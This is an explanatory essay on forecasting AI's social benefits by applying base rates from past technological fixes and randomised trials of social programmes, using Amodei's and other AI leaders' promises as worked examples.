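# Using the record of past technological fixes to forecast the social benefits of AI

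## Technological fixes and base rates

A technological fix is a technology offered as the solution to a social problem, in place of changing institutions or behaviour. Engineers, politicians and companies have proposed such fixes for poor schooling, disease, water shortages, riots and war, and some people now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to do more about such problems than any earlier machine. Many of the older fixes have had time to succeed or fail. Where researchers have measured how a technology affected the people it was meant to help, forecasters have evidence to start from besides the promise itself. Using that evidence requires some knowledge of evaluation methods and probability.

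### Weinberg's idea

The phrase "technological fix" comes from Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear physicist who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) traces the idea through his letters back to August 1965, when a week of rioting broke out in Watts, a neighbourhood of Los Angeles, after police treated a Black motorist harshly. Two days after the riots ended, Weinberg wrote to President Johnson's assistant for science and technology, observing that riots seemed to come in the hottest weather and suggesting that the slums be air-conditioned. In a second letter he estimated the cost at $40 million for some 150,000 dwellings. He wanted something cheap that might hold off the next riot while deeper changes took effect, and did not expect it to cure poverty or racism. By the autumn he was recommending the "Cheap Technological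 Fix" as a general way round social problems.

Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, preferred engineering to persuasion because it requires far fewer decisions. He argued that a social problem exists because many individuals behave in ways that society finds unacceptable. To solve it, reformers must change all those minds, often against each person's short-term interest. By comparison, organising the Manhattan Project was easy once Roosevelt had resolved to pursue atomic energy. A good fix therefore reduces the number of decisions that ordinary people have to make. For example, an intrauterine device requires one decision at the start, while the contraceptive pill requires one every day. Weinberg also thought that cheap computers could improve elementary teaching without first improving the teachers.

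Weinberg's most detailed example was water. He suggested that the government could build nuclear plants to desalinate seawater instead of persuading Californians to use less. He had little doubt that many dry coasts would have huge plants within ten to twenty years, and he expected the price to fall eventually below ten cents per thousand gallons, cheap enough for farming. Later readers can check this prediction because it includes a deadline and a price. Most of his other examples have neither.

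Weinberg was less naive than his critics sometimes suggested. He conceded that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another, and that they would mostly buy time rather than remove the need for social reform. In a later talk, *Beyond the Technological Fix*, Weinberg (1978) described a society patched with layers of band-aids. He added that social remedies have side effects too. The 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, which the United States adopted to save fuel, lengthened journeys, though by his reckoning it had probably also saved 10,000 lives a year. That estimate fits poorly with his general preference for technological fixes, because a speed limit works by changing behaviour.

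The historian Thomas Hughes, whom Johnston quotes, concluded that "most technological fixes leave us in a fix." This is a claim about frequency, so it needs a count. Neither the historians' cases nor Weinberg's provide a success rate, because the historians drew theirs from episodes they labelled as fixes in retrospect, and Weinberg chose examples that suited his argument.

Another line of criticism targets "solutionism", a term Evgeny Morozov popularised in his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*. He borrowed it from architecture and planning, where critics use it for grand, narrow answers to contested problems. His complaint is partly that the tools fail, but he also argues that solutionists define the problem to fit the tool, and that some of what they want to remove, such as ambiguity or inefficiency in politics, may be worth keeping. Online courses, one of his examples, can deliver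 facts to hundreds of thousands of students, but if education means learning to think critically, they solve a different problem. Measurement alone cannot answer this objection, because a study may find a real gain on an outcome that nobody should have been pursuing. The argument over which outcome matters has to come before the measuring.

### What an outcome evaluation must show

An outcome evaluation is a study of whether people ended up better off than they would have been without the intervention. The difficulty lies in the second half of that definition. Nobody can observe the same child, in the same year, both with a laptop and without one. Evaluators call the unobserved half the counterfactual, and the effect they are after is a subtraction:

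effect = average outcome with the intervention − average outcome the same people would have had without it

The World Bank handbook *Impact evaluation in practice* gives the example of rice farmers who receive small loans to buy fertiliser and a year later harvest 1,100 kilograms per hectare, up from 1,000. The extra 100 kilograms may not measure the effect of the loans, because the weather may also have changed. If there was a drought that year, the farmers would have harvested less than 1,000 kilograms without the loans, so the loans added more than 100 kilograms, whereas if the weather improved, they added less. Comparing borrowers with farmers who chose not to borrow is also unreliable, because the two groups may have differed from the start. The same problems arise when a school credits new tablets with a rise in marks the next year, or when a software firm judges its product by how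 well its keenest users are doing.

A randomised trial avoids both problems by randomly assigning people, schools or villages to receive the intervention or not. If the numbers are large enough, random assignment produces two groups that are alike on average, even in ways no one thought to measure. The group without the intervention can then stand in for the counterfactual, as long as nothing else happens to only one group.

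Often no lottery decided who got a technology, but researchers can sometimes use a natural experiment, in which an accident of timing, place or rule does roughly what random assignment does in a trial. The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), which guides British departments on evaluation, mentions phased launches and cut-off scores among the opportunities for a fair comparison. If a scholarship goes to every pupil who scores 60 or more, pupils who score 59 and 60 are nearly the same, but only those with 60 get the money. If a cable reaches one district three years before the next, the later district can show how the earlier one would have fared without it. But the timing may not be accidental. Telephone companies may build first where customers are rich, and then the comparison measures the effect of wealth along with that of the telephone. A lottery rules out this problem by design, but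 in a natural experiment researchers have to argue that the timing or rule was not otherwise related to the outcome.

Some effects are plain enough to need no comparison group. When a project pipes water into a village and people spend less time fetching it, the cause is obvious. The UK Government accepts this kind of direct observation only where evaluators are confident that nothing else would have changed.

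Studies measure their outcomes on different scales, so researchers often convert results into standard deviations (SD), a standard deviation being the usual measure of how widely an outcome is spread among people:

effect size in SD = (average of treated group − average of untreated group) ÷ spread of the outcome

If test scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, and treated pupils average 510 while untreated pupils average 500, the effect is 0.1 SD. When scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In a year group of a hundred, the pupil overtakes four others. A gain of 0.5 SD would move the same pupil to about the 69th percentile. Whether a gain of four places is worthwhile depends on what it costs, but it is far from transforming a pupil's education.

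A null result is an estimate that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It may mean that the intervention did nothing, as readers often assume, or that the study was too small to detect an effect. Suppose a trial randomly assigns 100 pupils to a program and another 100 to go without it. Chance differences between the groups give the estimate a margin of error of about 0.28 standard deviations (SD) either way. If the program raises scores by 0.1 SD, a trial of this size will detect the gain only about one time in nine. To detect it four times in five, the researchers would need about 1,570 pupils in each group. They would need even more if they randomly assigned whole schools, because pupils in the same school tend to be similar.

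The range around a trial's estimated effect is more informative than a verdict on whether the technology worked. A range of −0.02 to +0.02 SD rules out any gain that a parent would notice, while a range of −0.2 to +0.4 SD rules out very little. A forecaster who records both results as "did not work" will make technology look worse than it is.

### The story of the case and the record of similar cases

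A base rate is how often, or by how much, a kind of thing has succeeded in past cases. The set of past cases it comes from is the reference class. Both ideas are easy to state but hard to use, as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned from an experience he describes in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write an Israeli school textbook on decision making. After a year of good progress, each member wrote down how much longer the team would need, and the guesses clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. Fox, whose own guess minutes earlier had been in line with the others, replied that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated this team slightly below average.

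The book took eight more years, and the ministry's schools never used it. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and does not count it as evidence for the method, which is fair, since one accurate forecast cannot show that a method works. It is more telling that Fox knew the relevant history and did not think to consult it.

Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the American military's research agency, distinguishes between singular and distributional information. Singular information is about the case at hand, such as a novel's plot and its author's reputation. Distributional information is about how similar cases turned out, such as the usual sales of novels. People rely on the first and neglect the second, which Kahneman and Tversky thought was perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction. The error especially affects plans. A building opens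 on time only if there is no strike, late delivery or freak weather, each of which looks unlikely on its own. But if a plan can go wrong in twenty independent ways, each with a 5% chance, it has only a 36% chance of avoiding them all. A technological fix can also go wrong in many ways, even though its promoters can usually give a good answer about any one step.

None of this means throwing the singular information away. Kahneman and Tversky proposed starting from the class average and moving towards the intuitive estimate only as far as one's record of prediction justifies. Suppose novels of a certain type sell 4,000 copies on average, and an editor expects a new one to sell 12,000. Given two manuscripts, the editor can tell which will sell better 80% of the time. Guessing would manage 50%, and rescaling so that guessing scores zero and perfect foresight scores one gives 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.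 The corrected forecast is

4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

One objection is that such a method will almost never predict a runaway success, even though they do happen. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this, but replied that a fallible forecaster can correctly predict a few exceptional cases only by wrongly predicting many others. They also allowed that some questions are nearly unique and have little or no relevant record, such as the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of a cure for leukaemia. And they admitted that nobody had yet tested their procedure systematically. If AI is unlike anything before it, the record of earlier technologies will be less useful for forecasting its benefits, and much of the disagreement over those benefits stems from disagreement about how different AI is.

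### Adding new evidence to a base rate

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the arithmetic for combining a base rate with fresh evidence. Imagine 100 promises of a kind that has worked 10% of the time, so that ten are true and ninety are false. Each undergoes a pilot, a small early test. Say that 80% of the true promises produce a favourable pilot, and 20% of the false ones do too. A favourable pilot is then four times as likely if the promise is true. Eight true promises and eighteen false ones come through with good results, so the chance that a promise with a favourable pilot is true is

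8 ÷ (8 + 18) ≈ 31%.

The pilot has raised the chance of success from 10% on paper to 30%, so failure is still more likely. Someone who looked only at the pilot would probably have guessed much higher.

Both the base rate and the factor of four may be wrong. If half of such promises had worked in the past, rather than one in ten, the same pilot would have raised the probability to 80%, so the choice of past cases can matter more than the new evidence. The factor of four is too high if enthusiasts run the pilots in their best schools, with their own staff on hand, because perhaps 60% of the false promises will then look good as well. Out of every 100 promises, eight true ones and fifty-four false ones would have favourable pilots, so a favourable pilot would raise the probability from 10% to only about 13%.

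To apply this to AI, a forecaster first states the promise in terms that can be checked later: which outcome, for whom, by when and by how much. The forecaster then chooses past cases and reads their outcome evaluations to learn how often they helped and by how much. The next step is to ask why the disappointing ones fell short and whether the new promise shares their weaknesses. Only then does the forecaster adjust for whatever is new about AI and update on trials of AI itself, as in the pilot example. Finally, the forecaster compares the resulting estimate with experts' forecasts and, where they disagree, identifies which assumption accounts for the difference.

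## Stating the promise and choosing past cases to compare it with

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has made larger and more specific promises than most technology executives, so his claims are good for practice. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he supposes that someone builds "powerful AI". He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He then asks what would happen in the five to ten years after it arrives.

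His boldest predictions are about medicine. He estimates that major discoveries such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR come about once a year and drive more than half of all progress in biology, and that AI could make them at least ten times as often. The world would then get 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, including the end of most cancer and a human lifespan of about 150. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits would reach even the poorest countries in 5 to 10 years. For developing economies, he describes a "dream scenario" of 20% growth a year. In politics, he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, and he worries that it will improve propaganda and surveillance.

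Amodei attaches conditions to these claims, so quoting the 20% as his forecast misreads him. He is describing a world in which everything goes right, and he admits that his list of cures rests on no rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong in its details. He allows that intelligence cannot speed up some things, such as experiments on living cells. He is more confident that AI can invent treatments than that it can make poor countries rich, because growth also depends on institutions and on controlling corruption. He adds that the dream scenario will not happen by default. He devoted a sequel in January 2026 to the risks, though according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) he remained optimistic.

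### Turning a promise into a claim

Nobody can count "years of biological progress". To make the promise checkable, a forecaster needs an outcome, a population, a date and a threshold, along with an estimate of what would have happened anyway. Amodei supplies a usable outcome himself when he notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for several decades. At that pace the total fall would be

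1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% after 10 years,

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64% after 50 years,

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87% after 100 years.

One checkable version of the promise is therefore that the cancer death rate in the United States will fall by at least 64% within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, compared with 18% on the old trend. A fall of 30% would miss that target badly, but it would save a great many lives and amount to nearly 18 years of progress at the old rate. So a forecaster should estimate the size of the benefit as well as the chance of hitting the target.

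Amodei thinks that cuts of 95% or more in cancer deaths seem possible. At the old rate of decline, 2% a year, a 95% cut would take about 148 years. A century of progress at that rate, compressed into a decade, would cut deaths by only about 87%.

The date is harder to determine, because Amodei counts from the arrival of powerful AI. In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026, which would put the deadline between 2031 and 2036. Someone who thinks powerful AI is still five years away would put the deadline five years later, and if the starting date keeps moving, the promise can never be checked. To prevent this, the forecaster can either name a calendar year or agree beforehand on a test for whether powerful AI has arrived. Some outcomes also take longer to appear. A cure discovered in the ninth year will have saved few people by the tenth, and Amodei concedes that nobody may be able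 to tell within the decade whether the human lifespan has doubled.

Amodei's claim about poor countries sets a threshold of one half, but it is unclear what it is half of. If new treatments add ten years to life expectancy in rich countries, half of the benefit might mean that people in Chad gain five years, that half of the new drugs are on sale there, or that half of the patients who need them receive them. These measures could give very different results. He also suggests a goal that is easier to check, that the developing world become substantially healthier than the rich world is today. Life expectancy is a little over 60 in sub-Saharan Africa and around 80 in rich countries, so on that measure the region would have to gain about two decades of life in one decade.

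### Checking the growth figure

The dream scenario has enough numbers in it for a check by arithmetic. Amodei puts GDP per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. After ten years of 20% growth, the African figure would be

$2,000 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ $2,000 × 6.2 ≈ $12,400.

He says the scenario would bring the region to China's current GDP per person, roughly $13,000, in 5 to 10 years. If GDP per person grows by 20% a year, it would nearly reach that level after ten years, but only about $5,000 after five. If he instead means total GDP, as his wording suggests, and the region's population keeps growing by about 2.5% a year, GDP per person would reach only about $9,700 after ten years.

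Amodei adds that much of the rest of the developing world would end up richer than the United States is now. To get there in ten years, a country would have to start at about $12,000 per person. India is at less than $3,000 and would reach about $17,000. Adjusting for India's lower prices would narrow the gap, although Amodei's $2,000 figure for Africa is not adjusted in this way.

He cites as a precedent several East Asian economies that, by his account, grew by about 10% a year in the last decades of the 20th century. Ten years at 10% multiplies income by 2.6. Multiplying it by 6.2, as ten years at 20% would, takes about 19 years at 10%. The precedent therefore covers only half of the 20% growth rate he hopes for. He expects the other half to come from the natural spread of new technologies. He can cite the fast spread of mobile phones in Africa, but no country that grew by 20% a year as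 a result. The East Asian economies were also the best performers of their time. Governments in Latin America, Africa and South Asia had economic planners too, and most of their economies grew much more slowly.

GDP may be the wrong outcome to choose. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thinks GDP might plummet in a "forever deflationary world" where AI makes things very cheap, whereas Amodei hopes for a sixfold rise. A forecaster who waits to see which way GDP moves before defining success could count either result as a success. Statisticians can correct GDP for falling prices, but they have trouble valuing services that people get for free. It is safer to choose a physical outcome now as well, such as child deaths.

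### What other AI leaders have promised

Most recent promises are vaguer than Amodei's. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis announced in August 2026 that Hassabis would give up the daily running of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, told his staff that AI should now prove its value by helping to "finally cure diseases like cancer". He didn't say which cancers, in whom or by when. Six months earlier, he had said that drug discovery could become "1,000 times more efficient" by moving from the laboratory to the computer (Fortune, 2026). It is unclear what that number measures. If he meant time, a search that now takes ten years would take less than four days.

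In *Abundant Intelligence* (2025), Altman wrote that with ten gigawatts of computing power, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors, AI could perhaps work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on earth. He specified the amount of power but no date, and because he said "maybe", nobody could hold him to the claim if that much power were in use and cancer remained uncured.

A promise by OpenAI and the Gates Foundation is much easier to check. In OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026), they committed $50 million in money, technology and support to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Africa and the communities around them by 2028, beginning in Rwanda. The promise includes a place, a date and a threshold, but the threshold is the number of clinics, which is a proxy outcome, meaning something easy to count that stands in for the benefit. OpenAI says it will judge success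 by what improves care for patients and staff, but it sets no figure for how much care should improve.

Altman made the most complete promise in 2025, when OpenAI launched its Sora 2 video app. He wrote that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives were better than they would have been without it. If they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes and, if those failed, close the service. His statement covers every item on the checklist, including the comparison with life without the app, which most promises leave out. It would still be hard to test fairly, because a survey of current users would miss everyone who had stopped using the app. A randomised trial that paid some users to stop would provide better evidence.

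### From capability to life satisfaction

A discovery, a clinic with new software and a user who feels better off are successes at different stages of a five-stage process. A promise can come true at one stage and fail at the next.

| Link | Question | What to look for with an AI tool in rural clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the technology do the task? | Correct answers on test cases |
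| Availability | Can the intended people get it? | Clinics with the tool, electricity and a connection |
| Use | Do they use it, and keep using it? | Consultations in which nurses open it |
| Measured outcome | Are people better off than they would have been? | Illness and deaths, compared with similar clinics without it |
| Life satisfaction | Do people rate their own lives higher? | Patients' answers on a scale from 0 to 10 |

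AlphaFold has come much further along this chain for scientists than for patients. It has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and Fortune (2026) reports that over 3 million researchers use it. Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs to turn such predictions into medicines. As of January 2026, according to Fortune, the company had not begun a clinical trial of any drug, though it hoped to by the end of the year. Fiona Marshall, who heads biomedical research at the drug company Novartis, told the magazine that AI could eventually take five years off the average time to discover a drug, but that no algorithm could replace safety trials in people.

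Amodei replies that trials are slow mostly because the average new drug barely works, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect the benefit. A drug with a large effect needs a smaller trial and gets through faster, as the COVID vaccines did. He is right about the statistics, but his argument helps only if AI finds drugs that are much better than today's, and researchers would still need trials to find out whether it had.

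In the African clinics, OpenAI's target sits at availability. Suppose that the tool could prevent 40% of deaths from some disease when nurses use it, that 60% of clinics have it, and that nurses in those clinics open it for half of the patients who need it. If those patients are typical, the fall in deaths across the region would be

0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 12%.

A company could correctly report the 40%, and a ministry could correctly report the 60%. The real figure could be lower than 12% if the tool goes first to the best clinics, where good nurses already catch most cases, or higher if it goes where care is worst. In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledges a growing gap between what AI can do and what people experience. Elsewhere, the company forecast better drug development and wider access to personalised education but conceded that the way people live "has a lot of inertia".

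*Beyond the AI Hype*, a report by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, distinguishes between attention, capability, adoption and impact for similar reasons. It also collects the meanings that writers give to "transformative", which range from the reorganisation of some industries to a change as large as the industrial revolution. The report adopts the definition "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". A dictatorship with perfect surveillance would meet that definition, so a forecast that AI will be transformative is not a forecast that it will benefit people, although the two are often made together.

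The last link, life satisfaction, is the least predictable. Altman wrote in June 2025 that wonders become routine and that people's expectations will rise as quickly as AI's capabilities. If satisfaction depends on the gap between what people have and what they expect, then on his account it might not change at all. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, likewise suppose that the wonder of electric light wore off quickly but that what people did with the extra hours lasted. Average satisfaction also leaves out the main benefit of medicine, keeping people alive, because those who die are not there to answer the survey. A forecaster should report both links and still count a fall in child deaths as a benefit even if life satisfaction does not rise.

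### One promise, many reference classes

Once the claim is clear, the forecaster needs past cases to compare it with. Suppose a government plans to give every pupil an AI tutor. The tutor can accurately be described as an education programme, school software, a form of tutoring or an early use of a technology that may spread as widely as electricity. The reference class problem is that each description points to a different set of past cases, with its own base rate, and nothing about the tutor settles which set is correct.

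The choice of past cases can change the forecast enormously. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff used this method to estimate the chance that AI more capable than humans causes human extinction by 2070. He compared such AI with several classes of things, including invasive species, asteroids, governments, faulty products and earlier inventions. Depending on how he chose and combined these classes, the starting probability ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Critics call this "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps offering the comparison it prefers and nobody learns anything. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must believe in to reach a high or low number. His reply seems right, provided the forecaster shows the whole range and treats it as a starting point.

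People who disagree about which past cases to compare AI with often disagree about how technology changes in general. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society are less about technical facts than about this broader question. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, accepts that any single technology improves quickly and then levels off, but argues that each new technology builds on the last, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Someone who compares AI with single inventions will therefore expect a plateau, while someone who compares it with Kurzweil's whole sequence will not. Long trends can also mislead. Fisher and Severini cite the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

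Amodei considers another doubling of the human lifespan to be "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century. He concedes that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, whereas the next would require slowing ageing. Because the two gains depend on very different biology, the old trend is weak evidence that the new doubling will happen.

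In a post from early 2025, Altman placed human-level AI at the end of a line of tools that includes electricity, the transistor and the internet, then said it was hard not to think "this time it's different". He may be right about both. But a forecaster who uses the good record of earlier tools as evidence for AI has to count their delays and disappointments too, and should separately state any reasons for expecting AI to do better.

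### Three classes for judging AI's benefits

The broadest useful class of past cases is social programmes, meaning any organised attempt to improve people's lives, with or without new technology. Examples include job training, reading schemes and cash grants. Researchers have run many randomised trials of such programmes, so the evidence is plentiful and fairly reliable. But most of these programmes have little in common with AI except that the people running them were confident they would work.

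Programme technologies, such as laptops for pupils or improved stoves for villages, are a narrower group. A government, charity or firm delivers them to chosen people to solve a stated problem. The African clinic project and the government's AI tutor clearly belong here. The people who choose these technologies usually do not have to use them, so a minister may like a product that nurses or pupils leave unused.

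Society-wide technologies, such as electricity and the mobile phone, spread through most of a population and changed how it lived or worked. People mostly adopted them because they wanted them. Altman and Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, compare AI to electricity. They say that by the end of the 20th century Americans lived about 23 years longer and earned about 50% more than in the 1920s, and they partly credit electrification. The income figure seems far too low, since American output per person at least quadrupled in that time. More importantly, their before-and-after comparison doesn't separate the effects of electrification from those of some seventy years of other changes.

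This class also has an average that is biased upward, because it includes only technologies that spread and leaves out personal helicopters and other machines that never caught on. A forecaster who uses it must first estimate the chance that the new technology will spread. Chatbots largely have, but AI that runs laboratories or advises finance ministers has not. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, reported more than 950 million monthly users of its Gemini app alone in August 2026.

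The same device can belong to different classes in different roles. Mobile phones spread across Africa through ordinary markets, but a scheme that texts patients to take their pills is a programme technology. To choose a class, the forecaster can ask who decides to adopt the technology, who has to use it, and which link of the chain the promise concerns. It helps to answer these questions before looking up any base rates, because anyone who sees the rates first will be tempted to choose the class whose rate they prefer. Where two classes fit about equally well, the forecaster can make a forecast under each and report both.

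### Amodei's choice of class

For medicine, Amodei compares AI with past biomedical inventions. He says many technologies that worked, such as nuclear power and supersonic flight, have had much less effect than they could have because of regulation or misplaced fear. He thinks biomedical inventions are different because people generally deploy and use them once they exist. He credits the point to the journalist Matthew Yglesias and doesn't count how many such inventions were adopted.

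His claim has some merit. Patients want to get well, doctors have a duty to treat them, and insurers or governments often pay. A new drug also requires less of its users than a new way of running a school. But the words "once they exist" limit the claim. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials never win approval, and a record that starts after approval leaves those failures out. His claim therefore helps predict whether an available drug will be used, but not how often a promising molecule becomes a medicine.

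It also works much better for rich countries than for poor ones. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the last natural case occurred in 1977. Modern HIV drugs reached patients in Europe and North America years before most African patients could get them. Amodei acknowledges that many existing treatments have still not reached everyone who needs them, which is presumably why he expects only half of the benefits to reach the poorest countries in time. One could find a base rate for that forecast by listing every drug and vaccine approved in some past decade and calculating what share of the people in poor countries who needed each one were getting it ten years later.

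The essay also contains a less encouraging comparison class, the mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists who have been moving into biology for 30 years. Amodei observes that they have done well but have not had the transformative effect that people first hoped for. He sets this record aside because he expects powerful AI to do everything a biologist does, including designing and directing experiments, whereas earlier computing mostly analysed existing data. The record deserves less weight if he is right, but it may be the best guide available if laboratories mostly use AI to analyse data faster.

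### Why lists of past promises mislead

Any list of earlier promises depends on what people remember. Suppose that 20 of 100 promised fixes worked. An enthusiast remembers 15 of the successes and 5 of the failures, and concludes that 75% of such promises come true. A critic remembers 4 of the successes and 36 of the more spectacular failures, and concludes that 10% do. Both estimates are far from the true rate of 20%, even though every case on both lists is real.

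Successes can be forgotten because once a fix has worked for long enough, people stop thinking of it as a fix. Few people who turn on a tap think about the chlorine that keeps the water safe. Failures are usually forgotten because they were dull, as when a school buys software that teachers stop using by spring.

*Only a Constellation of Stars* (Reid, 2026) responds to Hassabis's ambition to "solve all disease" by describing 55 years of similar promises from respected institutions. By Reid's account, none of the promises was kept, although most led to real but mundane progress. This record is a fair reason to doubt that AI will literally solve all disease, but it is weak evidence about how much good such efforts do. Reid selected promises to cure everything, which almost have to fail, and the "mundane progress" may include treatments that would have counted as a triumph under a less ambitious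 promise.

Amodei's argument about discoveries has the opposite bias. He infers that talent matters more than money partly because breakthroughs such as CRISPR often came from small, scrappy projects that few people believed in. To know whether such projects are unusually productive, we would also have to count the ones that failed, most of which are forgotten. He also notes that biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. That delay is striking, but it too comes from a case where there was a discovery to be made.

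The available evidence also depends on which technologies people choose to evaluate. A company with a weak product has little reason to pay for a trial, so some of the worst technologies are never tested. Some of the best aren't tested either, because their benefits are too obvious to seem worth testing. A forecaster who reads only published trials will miss both groups, and it is hard to say in advance which omission matters more.

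A dataset that recorded each promise when someone made it, and later scored it against a social outcome, would avoid most of these problems. Freitas-Groff's count of major inventions goes part of the way. He asked what share of them proved transformative, and counted as though he had already seen half a success and half a failure:

estimated rate = (successes + 0.5) ÷ (cases + 1)

The adjustment keeps a short run of failures from producing an estimate of exactly zero. With no successes in 20 cases, the estimate is 2.4%. His estimates ranged from about 1% to 18%, depending on which inventions he included and how he defined success. He acknowledges that both choices were matters of judgement. He counted transformations whether they were good or bad, so even the 18% figure does not show how often inventions were beneficial.

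Records are more reliable when someone fixed the list of cases before anyone knew the results. If an agency commissions 100 trials and publishes all 100, the record doesn't depend on which ones enthusiasts or critics remember.

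## How often trials of social programmes find a benefit

The sociologist Peter Rossi, a leading American expert on evaluating government programmes, proposed in *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules* (1987) that the expected effect of any large social programme is zero. Under this Iron Law, a forecaster should start from zero before reading anything about the programme at hand. According to his Stainless Steel Law, better evaluations are more likely to find no effect, because a good design rules out flattering comparisons. According to his Zinc Law, officials evaluate only the programmes that are likely to fail. Nobody had rigorously tested old-age pensions, for example, because they plainly raise old people's incomes.

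Even in 1987 Rossi called the laws slightly overdrawn, and he listed exceptions. Pensions and Medicare had greatly improved old people's lives, subsidised family planning clinics had reduced births, and psychotherapy patients were about a third of a standard deviation better off than untreated people. But job retraining, prisoner rehabilitation and most new teaching methods had shown little benefit, and he knew of no social policy that matched the smallpox vaccine.

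Sixteen years later, in *The “Iron Law of Evaluation” Reconsidered*, Rossi (2003) told a conference that his original paper had caused him considerable embarrassment. He had done no empirical research for it and had relied on his impression from reading a large number of evaluations. Since then he had seen many good evaluations with worthwhile effects, and he said that the Iron and Stainless Steel Laws could not be taken seriously as first stated. He still believed that most evaluations found little or nothing, though again he had no figures. He also thought that small agencies without enough money or skill carried out the great majority of evaluations, and that nobody should trust their results, whether or not they showed a benefit. A useful count of how often trials find a benefit has to exclude those studies.

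### What the counts show

Others have done the count that Rossi had not. *Randomized Controlled Trials Commissioned by the Institute of Education Sciences Since 2002* (2013) covers 90 programmes tested in trials that the research arm of the US Department of Education commissioned. Good Science Project's *Why We Still Need Many More RCTs in Education* (2024) repeats the search for later years and adds 105 randomised studies that a federal clearinghouse had reviewed. *Federal Efforts Towards Investing in Innovation in Education Through the i3 Fund* (Goodson, McCormick and colleagues, 2024) examines a $1.4 billion programme that paid for new ideas in schools and required an independent evaluation of each. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) combines 141 trials funded by the Education Endowment Foundation in England or a federal evaluation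 centre in the United States.

For crime, Megan Stevenson's *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* (2023) relies on a survey by the criminologists Farrington and Welsh of fifty years of English-language trials with at least 100 participants. In Vital City's *When ‘Can’t Miss’ Programs Fail*, Jeffrey Liebman, who runs a Harvard laboratory that helps governments deliver services, cites a review of ten large federal trials.

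| Collection | Studies or programmes | Share with a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| US education institute, to 2013 | 90 | 12% (11) |
| The same, leaving out trials with major flaws | 77 | 9% (7) |
| US education institute, since 2013 | 16 | 19% (3), with 3 more mixed |
| Randomised studies in the federal clearinghouse | 105 | 21% (22) |
| i3 education fund | 148 | 26% (39) |
| English and American school trials | 141 | 23% (32) |
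| Crime trials | 122 | 24% (29) |
| Large US federal programmes | 10 | 10% (1), a modest benefit |

The i3 percentage depends on the denominator. The fund made 172 grants, of which 148 had finished evaluations, and 39 of those found at least one significant benefit for pupils and no significant harm. But Goodson and colleagues counted benefits only from evaluations that met the government's standards of evidence, and only 112 did. The rate among those is therefore 39 out of 112, or 35%.

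Definitions of success differ too. The 2013 count used pupils' achievement rather than teachers' knowledge, and later results rather than early ones. It also classed two statistically significant gains, of 0.05 and 0.06 standard deviations, as "weak or no positive effects". Counting those two as successes would make the rate 13 out of 90, or 14%.

Several of these eight rows include the same American school trials, so they are not independent confirmations. The trials are also mostly American, with 82 English school trials as the main exception, and none deals with health or farming in poor countries. That makes them a weak guide to a project like OpenAI's African clinics. In the school trials, the comparison pupils still had teachers and lessons, so a null result means the new programme did no detectable good beyond what schools were already doing.

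The federal trials tested established programmes rather than untried ideas, which makes their results in some ways the most sobering. Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews such trials, lists 13 of them, including those of the Head Start preschools and the Job Corps training scheme. Eleven showed either no significant benefit on the main outcomes or a small one that disappeared soon after people left the programme. Some of the activities that these programmes funded did seem to work, though, so a programme can have a disappointing average result even when part of it is useful.

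Sims, Anders and colleagues, in *Experimental education research*, looked at the Education Endowment Foundation's trials in England up to 2025. They found the trials' estimates no more precise than before, and they report that only two of the foundation's programmes have shown a consistent effect.

### The average effect

The Iron Law holds that the average effect of social programmes is zero. For school programmes this is false, but only narrowly. Across the 141 trials, which involved 1.2 million pupils, Lortie-Forgues and Inglis found a mean effect of 0.06 SD, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.08. Unpublished failures do not explain this gain, because both funders publish every result and require evaluators to register their analysis in advance.

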